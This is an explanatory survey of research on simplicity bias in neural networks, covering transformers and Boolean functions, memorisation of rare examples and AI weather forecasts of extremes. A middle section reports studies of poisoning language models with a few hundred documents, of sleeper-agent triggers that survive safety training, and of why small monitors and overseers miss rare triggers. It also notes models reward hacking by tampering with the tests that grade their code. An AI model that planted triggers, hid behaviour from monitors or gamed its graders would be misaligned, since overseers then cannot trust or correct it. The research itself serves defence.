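A transformer combines information through attention, which computes weighted averages over positions, with weights that add up to 1. If attention spreads over all n positions, a single bit contributes only about 1/n to the average. Flipping any one bit reverses the answer to PARITY, so that contribution must be enough to change the transformer's output.

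Another step, layer normalisation, makes this possible. It subtracts the mean from a list of values and divides the result by their standard deviation. When the values are almost equal, the standard deviation is tiny, so dividing by it greatly magnifies their differences. A transformer can therefore compute PARITY in principle, and other researchers had already built one that does by hand. But a small change to the parameters can change a tiny standard deviation by a large factor and ruin the magnification.

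Picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each point is a setting of the parameters. Training moves downhill towards a minimum. Hahn and Rofin measure the steepness around a solution by moving the parameters a small distance ρ in a random direction and averaging the squared change in the output. For a sufficiently wide transformer whose outputs are −1 and 1, they prove that this change is at least about

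(average sensitivity) / n

for long enough inputs, however small ρ is. For PARITY the ratio is 1, which is also the squared error of a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. Almost any slight nudge therefore destroys the solution if the inputs are long enough. The ratio shrinks towards zero for MAJORITY, FIRST and AND, so for them the theorem doesn't imply a steep minimum.

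In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the loss minima for PARITY grew steadily steeper as the strings got longer. The minima for MAJORITY and FIRST were orders of magnitude flatter and changed little. When transformers learned 25-bit PARITY, the steepness rose sharply just as the loss fell to zero.

To see how this affects generalisation, Hahn and Rofin labelled all 1,024 ten-bit strings with a random function and trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of them. The transformer's labels for the full set formed a less sensitive function than the original, especially when it had trained on fewer examples. New transformers trained on every string also found flatter minima for this less sensitive function than for the original. If a true rule changes abruptly between the training examples, a transformer will tend to miss some of those changes.

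A transformer can avoid the obstacle by computing PARITY in steps, writing down a running answer after each bit so that every step depends only on the previous answer and the next bit. The minima then stayed flat even for strings of about 300 bits. A function that is hard for a language model to compute in one step may therefore be easy if the model can write out its reasoning.

Hahn and Rofin's theorem applies to very long inputs to encoders, which are transformers where every position can use information from every other. Most language models are decoders, where a token can use only what comes before it. The theorem describes the loss landscape but not the path that training takes through it.

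### Functions with no insensitive inputs

Two functions can have the same average sensitivity even if their sensitivity varies differently across inputs. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, by Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), therefore examines this variation, especially the inputs with sensitivity 0, where changing any single bit leaves the output the same.

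Kövér and colleagues consider a transformer with L layers and D values at each position, and draw its parameters at random. They prove that, with probability 1, once the input length N is large enough, the transformer has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs with sensitivity 0. PARITY has no such inputs at any length. The parameter settings that compute it for arbitrarily long strings therefore have zero volume, much as a line has zero area, and a random draw will almost surely miss them.

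This preference for low sensitivity isn't just a result of insensitive functions being more common, since a function chosen at random has only about a 63% chance of having even one input with sensitivity 0. In the paper's experiments, randomly drawn transformers had far more such inputs than the theorem guarantees, and the preference persisted after training.

The same theorem rules out FIRST for long enough inputs. FIRST has an average sensitivity of only 1, but flipping the first bit always changes the output, so it has no inputs with sensitivity 0 either. Yet transformers reliably learned FIRST at moderate lengths. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge this apparent contradiction and explain that the theorem applies only beyond some length, which may be greater than any that matters in practice.

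A rough calculation puts that length at about 535 bits or more for a model with the dimensions of the language model LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 values per position. For such a model, the theorem guarantees about N⁵⁹ insensitive inputs, but there are only 2ᴺ strings of N bits, and N⁵⁹ exceeds that number at shorter lengths. The guarantee therefore can't apply to the 20-bit strings in the table, and it may start well above 535 bits.

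In practice, developers add a small constant to the variance in layer normalisation so that the network never divides by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this constant, the only functions a transformer can compute with a fixed margin of confidence on arbitrarily long strings are constant ones. Transformers do useful work at practical lengths, so neither theorem is a good guide to what a particular model can learn. The experiments are better evidence, and they support a real difficulty with PARITY but not with FIRST.

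### High scores for the wrong function

A transformer that fails to learn PARITY gets about half its answers wrong, so its developers will notice. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying failure, in which transformers learned the wrong function but still scored almost as well as possible on validation data.

The researchers generated random strings, computed the label for each, and then flipped each bit with probability p. They trained the transformer on the corrupted strings with the correct labels, and validated it on examples with the same kind of errors. They wanted to find out whether it would learn the original function well enough to label clean strings correctly.

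The best function for corrupted strings may differ from the original function. Take AND on five bits, with each bit flipped 20% of the time. If the transformer receives 11111, the chance that the original string was also 11111 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the best answer is no, as it is for every other string. A network that always answers no will get 31 of 32 validation examples right on average, and no function can do better. On clean strings, it will get 11111 wrong, which is the only string for which AND is true.

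A network that outputs accurate probabilities would still give 33% for 11111 and at most about 8% for any other string. An alarm threshold of 20% would recover AND exactly, but the usual threshold of 50% would miss 11111.

Peters and colleagues tested 3,200 random functions, each of which depended on a few of ten bits, at error rates from 0 to 30%. They trained transformers on 5,000 examples and validated them on 10,000. The transformers came close to the best possible validation accuracy and showed little sign of overfitting. On clean strings, however, they succeeded only when the original function had about the same sensitivity as the best function for corrupted strings, and about the same accuracy on corrupted strings. The best function for corrupted strings was never more sensitive than the original and was usually less sensitive.

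The team also derived a formula for the average size of this effect. For random functions of many bits, the best function for corrupted strings has an average sensitivity of about

(n/π) arccos(2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²))

With p at 20%, this comes to about 0.34n, compared with 0.5n for the original functions, so the errors alone remove nearly a third of the sensitivity.

The transformers' own bias may not explain this result, because any learner that minimises validation error would choose the same substitute. To separate the two causes, Peters and colleagues tested a function that outputs 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1. Its substitute is much less sensitive but only about equally accurate on corrupted strings. The transformers still moved towards the substitute. LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training examples.

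The researchers then changed the loss to reward sensitivity, and some transformers learned the original function. This is good evidence that simplicity bias had kept them from learning it. The new loss isn't yet a practical remedy, because it worked only for a narrow range of reward sizes. It also failed for a version of MAJORITY whose substitute was much more accurate than the original on corrupted strings.

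Tests on the most familiar functions would have given a misleadingly good impression. Transformers learned parities over a few positions, and majorities over an odd number of them, despite the errors. In the majority experiments, the median transformer often beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But these functions are unusual because the original function also gives the best predictions on corrupted strings. With PARITY, for instance, an even number of flips leaves the answer unchanged, and an even number is at least as likely as an odd one when the flip probability p is below 50%.

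It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Peters and colleagues used independent errors in random bits, and at error rates below about 10% the original function was usually still the best one. They acknowledge that natural data may not be noisy enough for the effect to appear. But rare functions can stop being the best choice at much lower error rates. For AND on 20 bits, always answering no becomes the best choice once the error rate exceeds about 3.4%, because the chance that all 20 bits are error-free then falls below one half.

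### PARITY and AND

PARITY and AND on 20 bits show why difficulty for the architecture and invisibility in the data are separate problems.

PARITY has sensitivity 20 at every input. It requires a steep minimum, and transformers often fail to learn it in a single step, though they can succeed at this length. AND outputs 1 for only one of the 1,048,576 inputs. Its sensitivity is 20 at that input, 1 at each of the 20 strings with a single 0, and 0 everywhere else. Its average sensitivity is therefore (20 + 20)/1,048,576, or about 0.00004.

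Hahn and Rofin's theorem doesn't imply a steep minimum for AND, and AND has far more inputs with sensitivity 0 than Kövér and colleagues' theorem about such inputs requires. Their result for layer normalisation with the added constant rules out every non-constant function on long enough strings, so it doesn't single out AND as difficult. AND also has a short description, since its list of outputs is a long run of 0s with a single 1, but a function that always outputs 0 is even simpler and is right on 99.9999% of inputs. Training therefore barely pushes the network away from that constant function, whereas it keeps doing so for PARITY because the function is right on only half the inputs.

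AND is exactly as sensitive as PARITY at the string of all 1s, where flipping any bit changes the output. Its average sensitivity is still low because very few inputs are sensitive, just as an average error rate can be low despite a rare failure. A trigger phrase that works only if every character matches behaves like AND, so low average sensitivity is no evidence that a model has no triggers.

AND isn't simple by every measure, either. It is the string equivalent of the narrow spike in the discussion of frequency. Writing it as a sum of parities takes all 1,048,576 of them, each with a weight of 1/1,048,576. If a network kept only the parities over five positions or fewer, its output for the string of all 1s would be about 0.02 instead of 1.

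The formula of Marty and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much data a network needs to learn AND. Suppose a network gives every string a one-in-1,048,576 chance of being the special one. Each appearance of the special string then adds 20 bits to the network's loss, and the small chance it gives to all the other strings adds about 1.4 bits per appearance. If the description of AND is 100 bits longer than that of the constant function, the reduction in loss from learning AND exceeds those 100 bits after about five appearances, which takes about 4.9 million randomly chosen strings. A random training set of 5,000 strings, the size that Peters and colleagues used, would have about a 0.5% chance of including the special string even once.

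Developers who know about the special string can make it common in training. If it accounts for half the training examples, the constant function wastes one bit per example, and about 100 examples are enough to offset the bits needed to describe AND. But if the other half are random strings, a rule that checks only ten of the 20 positions will be wrong on one in 1,024 of them. A network that learned this rule would pass most small tests but respond to 1,024 strings instead of one. To teach the exact rule, the developers would also need near misses, such as strings with a single 0.

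The length of a rule's description also depends on what the network has already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, the initial training on broad data, shortens the description of complex rules, so a network needs fewer examples to adopt them. If pretraining cut the extra bits needed to describe AND from 100 to 20, a single appearance of the special string would be enough to offset them.

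## If networks prefer simple functions, how do they learn rare behaviour?

Large networks easily memorise exceptions despite preferring simple functions, so this preference does not guarantee that they will smooth over rare misbehaviour. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that image-recognition networks can reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, even when every label is random. No simple rule links those photographs to their labels, so the networks must store the labels more or less individually.

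### Why memorising rare examples can pay off

Feldman argues that memorising rare examples can be necessary for good accuracy. Real data usually have a long tail of subgroups that are each very rare, such as one bird species photographed from behind in thick leaves. A training set of n examples will contain exactly one example from each of many such subgroups. Remembering that example's label helps if the subgroup makes up about 1/n of the data, because a similar case will probably turn up again, but it is almost useless if the subgroup is far rarer. The learner can't tell from a single example how rare the subgroup is.

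Suppose a training set has a million photographs. The world contains 1,000 rare species that each account for one in a million photographs, and a million oddities that each account for one in a billion. On average, about 368 of the species and about 1,000 of the oddities appear exactly once in the training set. Only 27% of these one-off examples are worth memorising, but the learner cannot distinguish them from the rest, so it does best to memorise them all.

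Feldman's theorem makes this precise. Let α be the true frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. The average frequency of a subgroup that appears exactly once in training is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is an average over the possible frequencies. In the example above, τ₁ is about 0.27/n. The theorem then gives

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off training examples that the learner gets wrong)

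The proof splits the error into two parts. The first comes from subgroups missing from the training set, where no learner can beat the best available guess. The second comes from subgroups in the training set and is avoidable, because the learner has seen the right label. Feldman assumes that labels and frequencies are independent, so the learner's mistakes don't fall mainly on the least frequent subgroups. Each mistake on a one-off example therefore adds τ₁ to the error on average.

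Feldman also considers a case with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common subgroup has frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guessed on the one-offs would get 90% of them wrong, which would add about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47) to its error.

The argument depends on the data having a long tail of rare cases, with one-off labels that can't be worked out from the other examples. Evidence suggests that real data often meet both conditions. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect the result. In one comparison that Feldman cites, it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. The examples that privately trained models get wrong are mostly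 outliers or unusual cases. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of them.

So developers who select networks for accuracy will tend to get networks that memorise. The theory applies equally to useful and harmful examples.

### Facts that appear only once

Language models often get rare facts wrong, which seems to conflict with the idea that they memorise easily. *PhantomBench* (2026) calls it well established that the rarer a concept is in a model's pretraining data, the more likely the model is to fabricate information about it.

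Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical explanation for some of these errors. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and define the singleton rate, sr, as the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. With at least 99% probability, a model that has had only pretraining has an error rate of at least

sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

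Here m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If 20% of a billion birthday examples were singletons, the bound would be about 19% minus δ. With a million examples, it would fall below 8%.

Singletons matter because, by an estimate of Alan Turing's, the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If many birthdays appear once, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess those. A model could remember every birthday in its training data and still have this error rate, so the theorem doesn't show that models forget facts they see only once. The model could avoid the errors by answering "I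 don't know", but ordinary pretraining doesn't produce that habit. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper, finds no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tests what models retain by inserting biographies, book passages and test questions into pretraining data, with each text appearing up to 256 times. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. With the smaller training set, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the tests. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set, and a model that saw the texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end.

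### How few documents can implant a trigger

The results for triggers are more worrying. In data poisoning, an attacker slips documents into the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were generally trained on proportionally more text. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

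Poisoning the training text with 250 documents worked at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack still worked on the largest model even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples). They trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still mostly refused when a similar phrase replaced the trigger, so it had learned a fairly exact rule. *SilentCall* (2026) confirms that the absolute number matters for AI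 agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) and reports that the training loss showed no warning sign.

### Does further training remove a trigger?

After pretraining, developers post-train a model to turn it into an assistant, and this usually includes safety training. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened a planted behaviour, but they didn't test realistic post-training.

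In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger was present. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional misalignment* that the behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training. Souly and colleagues report that it was more likely to persist in larger models.

Later results are mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two Llama models. Training on helpful, harmless and honest answers mostly failed to remove the planted behaviour, but training the models to talk like a pirate mostly succeeded. This suggests that persistence depends on the details of both the planting and the later training. It doesn't contradict the original experiment, which hadn't tried pirate training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that behaviour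 planted in pretraining could survive clean post-training, especially in larger models, and that tests on ordinary inputs did not reveal it.

The trigger's complexity may matter too. Researchers at MATS, an AI safety research programme, trained models to change their behaviour when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Safety fine-tuning was effective against this trigger but worked poorly against simpler ones, though the difference was smaller in the larger model.

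### Context-dependent misbehaviour without an attacker

Models can also acquire something like a trigger by accident. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score in training without doing the intended task, for example by tampering with the tests that grade its code. In November 2025, Anthropic published a paper on models that learned to do this in a realistic training setup. The models also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, an example of emergent misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents, where someone who ran only the chat tests would not have seen it.

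Dubiński and colleagues studied this effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. In one dataset, recipes contained a poisonous ingredient only if they included fish. The researchers then asked the models unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue that resembled the harmful training examples. The cue could be a mention of the sea, a request to format the answer as Python code, or a statement that the answer was for a class.

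| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
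| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The harmless examples reduced misalignment overall, but also taught the models when not to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that the usual remedies work mainly on the general ones. Their experiments were small and artificial, but developers routinely combine data from many sources, so similar mixtures could easily arise in practice.

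The cues can be hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples that gave it the persona of Adolf Hitler, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They hoped the resulting models would show the persona only when given that instruction. Without any instruction, most of the models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the original instruction they nearly always did, and some also did so when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character.

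Released models have milder versions of the same problem. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 13. They attribute such failures to accidental patterns in post-training data, which developers assemble from many separate datasets. For Tülu 3, whose training data is public, they could often trace a failure to a specific pattern.

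Checking training examples one at a time may not prevent this. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context, but the models carried the behaviour into contexts where it was wrong. On questions about gender equality, fine-tuning raised misalignment from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model.

### Why simplicity bias barely resists a trigger

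These results are compatible with simplicity bias, because a trigger is a short rule with a consistent training signal. In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, suppose that a trigger rule takes L extra bits to describe and saves b bits on each of k poisoned documents. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so the network predicts them equally well with or without the rule. The rule is worth adopting when

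k × b > L

The number of clean documents doesn't appear in this condition. If the rule costs 5,000 bits and saves 50 bits per poisoned document, just over 100 poisoned documents are enough, whether the training set contains a million documents or a billion. This would explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant, though Souly and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

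The account leaves out forgetting, so it doesn't explain why Wei and colleagues found weaker memorisation in larger training sets. Their results may differ from those of Souly and colleagues because a trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so clean training rarely changes the model's response to it, whereas a biography shares names and phrases with many other documents. The experiments also measured different things. Souly and colleagues looked for a drastic change in output, while Wei and colleagues looked for recall of particular texts.

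Spectral bias may even help the network learn a trigger. In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive, using data that included a planted trigger. The mapping from triggered reviews to answers was almost entirely low-frequency, and BERT learned it faster than the real task. However, every triggered review had the same target answer, so BERT could fit them all with a constant output. The analysis therefore doesn't measure the sudden change between a clean review and a triggered one. It suggests that the response is easy to learn once the network can detect the trigger, and language models can easily detect a distinctive word.

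When networks miss something, the training signal for it is usually weak, as it was for the AND function on random strings and for the complex features that Shah and colleagues' networks ignored. The signal for a trigger is stronger. Ignoring the trigger is a simpler rule, but a network that does so gets every poisoned example wrong.

### Why an overseer can miss what a model has learned

A model can therefore contain a rare behaviour that its overseer (the reward model, monitor or person checking it) cannot anticipate. The model may have trained on hundreds of examples of the trigger, while the overseer has probably seen none. A smoothness prior in the overseer makes this worse, because a prompt with the trigger may look almost identical to thousands of harmless ones.

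Developers often use small models as monitors because they are cheap to run, but small models seem to retain less about rare cases. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model memorised texts after training on fewer copies than a 1-billion-parameter model needed. Feldman's theory also implies that compressing a model, or otherwise limiting its ability to memorise, can harm accuracy most on rare subgroups. A small monitor might therefore lack some of the larger model's knowledge of rare cases even if both were trained on the same data. None of these experiments compared a model with its monitor, so the size of this gap is unclear.

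Random testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 125 trillion sequences, and trying a million of them per second would take about four years. The search is easier for someone who has the training data. Most of the cues that Dubiński and colleagues used came from the harmful examples or the instructions that accompanied them. *ProtegoFed* (2026) suggests that the low-frequency pattern of planted rules could help separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Researchers can also plant behaviours to check whether a detection method works.

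An overseer doesn't always need to anticipate the trigger, because the behaviour may be obvious when it occurs. Almost any monitor would flag a page of gibberish. A subtle security flaw in working code is much harder to catch, because the overseer would need both the expertise to recognise it and a reason to look for it.

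## What does training on average error do to extreme events?

A network can have all the information it needs about a rare event and still never predict it if developers train it to give a single number and score that number by average squared error. Weather forecasting is a good test case because forecasters find out every day whether they were right.

### Why the best single forecast can hide an extreme

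Suppose that, given everything a forecaster knows, tomorrow's temperature has a 1% chance of reaching 45°C and will otherwise be 30°C. A forecast of x then has an expected squared error of

0.99(x − 30)² + 0.01(x − 45)²

This is smallest at x = 0.99 × 30 + 0.01 × 45 = 30.15. More generally, if an outcome Y has mean μ, then

E[(x − Y)²] = (x − μ)² + Var(Y)

The variance Var(Y) doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best forecast is always μ, the average outcome given what the forecaster knows. Statisticians call this the conditional mean.

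A heat alarm set at 40°C doesn't go off when the forecast is 30.15°C. The forecast would reach 40°C only if the chance of 45°C were at least two-thirds. Training on absolute error doesn't help, because the best forecast is then the median, which stays at 30°C until the chance of 45°C passes one half. A larger network wouldn't help either, since 30.15°C already minimises expected squared error.

Lowering the alarm threshold to 30.1°C would catch this day, but the alarm would also go off on a day that is certain to reach exactly 30.15°C. You can't tell the two days apart from a single number.

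The effect of training on average error depends on how uncertain the outcome is. If today's measurements fixed tomorrow's temperature exactly, the conditional mean would equal that temperature, however extreme. But the atmosphere is chaotic, so small uncertainties grow, and the average of the possible futures becomes smoother as the forecast extends further ahead.

### Forecasting probabilities

A probabilistic forecast for the same day would give a 1% chance of 45°C, and a city could decide whether that risk justified opening its cooling centres. Researchers train or judge such forecasts with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

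The Brier score is a simple example. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the true probability is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest at p = q. This is the earlier formula again, because the mean of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1. So squared error can work perfectly well for rare events if the network predicts the event's probability instead of the temperature.

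The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold z:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, y is the observed temperature, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. To focus on extremes, researchers can add up the score only over thresholds z above some high value. This threshold-weighted score is still proper.

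Under a proper score, the true forecast has the best expected score, but the margin can be small. In the example, the correct forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.1485, while a forecast that rules out 45°C altogether gets 0.15. Ignoring the extreme worsens the score by only about 1%, and this difference shrinks further as the event becomes rarer.

A probabilistic weather forecast is usually an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 separate forecasts called members. Each member describes one possible future, and the share of members above a threshold estimates the probability of exceeding it.

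### Do AI models miss record-breaking weather?

A forecast can miss a record-breaking event for at least three reasons. The loss may have pulled the forecast towards the mean, the training data may have contained nothing similar, or the forecast may have been reasonable but the evaluation metric made it look bad.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, favoured the explanation based on training data. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a high-resolution model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that solves the equations of atmospheric physics. All four models give one value for each place and time. The researchers defined a record as any value beyond the local extreme for that calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied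 most of the AI models' training data. There were 162,751 such heat records on land in 2020, about one in every 1,100 combinations of place and time.

GraphCast and FuXi had lower average temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it describes). But HRES forecast record heat, cold and wind better than all three AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolating beyond the range of their training data, and expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble.

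But a perfect, uncapped forecast of the mean would produce much the same pattern. Suppose the forecasts vary around the normal temperature with a standard deviation of 4°C, and the unpredictable remainder has a standard deviation of 2°C. If both follow bell curves and are independent, the remainder accounts for 2²/(4² + 2²), or one fifth, of the total variance. The forecast will therefore be 2°C too low on average on days that turn out 10°C above normal, and 3°C too low on days that turn out 15°C above normal.

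Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the extrapolation argument in *Beyond the record*. They also found that the temperature rankings for 2020 depended on which estimate of the actual weather they used. The three AI models had smaller errors on record temperatures than HRES when compared with ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that the models had trained on, but HRES did best when compared with ECMWF's operational estimate. For wind records, HRES was more accurate with either estimate, so the AI models' weakness there is harder to attribute to the choice of estimate.

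### The forecaster's dilemma

If researchers score only the days when an extreme occurred, they reward forecasters for predicting extremes all the time, a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. In the earlier example, someone who forecast 45°C every day would have no error on the days that reached 45°C, and the 99% of days with a false alarm wouldn't count. In general, the best forecast under such a test is the average outcome given that an extreme occurs, E[Y | Y > t], however unlikely the extreme is.

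*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by testing HRES and three AI models on the same records from 2022. Zhang also led the study of records described above. The table shows the results for heat, combining lead times from one to ten days.

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
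|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records, but it also forecast one and a half times as many records as occurred. It was generally the best model when scored only on the observed records. At longer lead times, it did considerably worse than every AI model on a threshold-weighted squared error that also counts false alarms.

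The second metric also favours forecasts of the mean, and it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. A health service that would accept ten false alarms to avoid one missed heatwave shouldn't use it to choose a model.

Biegert and colleagues then separated how much information each forecast contained from how well its values matched what happened on average. The models' forecasts contained roughly similar amounts of information about extremes, and most of the differences in score came from the mismatch. An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), was more favourable to AI. Biegert, Allen and colleagues used the same statistical method to convert each model's single forecasts into probabilities, and the AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, then gave the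 most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. But they fitted the conversion to the test data, so the scores show what the forecasts could achieve rather than what a user would have received.

### What changed with probabilistic models

Comparing AI ensembles with physics-based ensembles avoids much of this difficulty. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. In forecasts of record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext2's Brier score was 24% better than the ECMWF ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better.

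The AI ensembles were also less likely to miss a record completely. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. For London's record on 19 July 2022, every physics-based member was too cool even 12 hours ahead, while the AI models gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

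Wessel and colleagues also compared HRES with the average of the physics-based ensemble. On record-breaking days, HRES forecast the higher temperature more than 80% of the time. Both forecasts come from the same kind of physical model, so this is good evidence that averaging can dampen extremes even without a neural network.

An ensemble with a low miss rate can still forecast too many records. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's miss rate to 9–16%, as low as WeatherNext2's, but the corrected ensemble forecast about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. WeatherNext2 forecast about the right number.

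These results also depend on the reference data, ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which both AI models had trained on. When ERA5 was the reference instead, the physics-based ensemble was sometimes better at predicting records. The two datasets often disagree about what counts as a record. One contains 795,818 records and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. At weather stations, the AI ensembles still did better, but 50–52% of records were hotter than any of their members predicted, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

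Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how far this advantage extends beyond the old record by raising the threshold in steps, measured in standard deviations of past monthly maximums. In forecasts two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one at the old record, and 55–62% better at two standard deviations above it. A hard cap on forecasts at the training maximum would have made the advantage shrink.

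However, with the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext2's gain came from giving less probability to records that didn't happen. At the highest threshold, the physics-based ensemble forecast about eight times as many heat records as occurred, while WeatherNext2 forecast about two-thirds of the number that occurred. Only 28 cases crossed that threshold, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the physics-based ensemble may have scored worse because its normal climate differs slightly from that of ERA5, which they used to define the records.

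The results for cold were more reassuring. At the highest threshold, WeatherNext2's average penalty on the records that did occur was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. The results for wind were mixed, and one small AI model was worse than the physics-based ensemble at every threshold.

Probabilistic AI models can forecast local records better than a leading physics-based system, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues expected. This doesn't prove that the models extrapolate, because weather that sets a record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and global training data include both cities.

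### When the training data contains nothing similar

Researchers can test extrapolation directly by removing extremes from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with the AI model FourCastNet. They removed every training sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. The removed samples made up a quarter of the data, so the researchers also trained a control version with a quarter removed at random and the strong cyclones kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting parameters and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms.

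The control version did about as well as one trained on all the data. The version trained without strong cyclones predicted that storms would stop strengthening near the top of the intensity range in its training data. If a storm was already stronger than that at the start of the forecast, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. It was as accurate on global weather as the other versions, so the usual metrics did not reveal this failure. All versions used the same loss function, so this is strong evidence that the missing data caused the failure.

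Strong tropical cyclones in other oceans can partly make up for missing training examples. Versions of the model trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean could still forecast some Category 5 storms there. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though their pressures were just as low, probably because different physical processes drive them.

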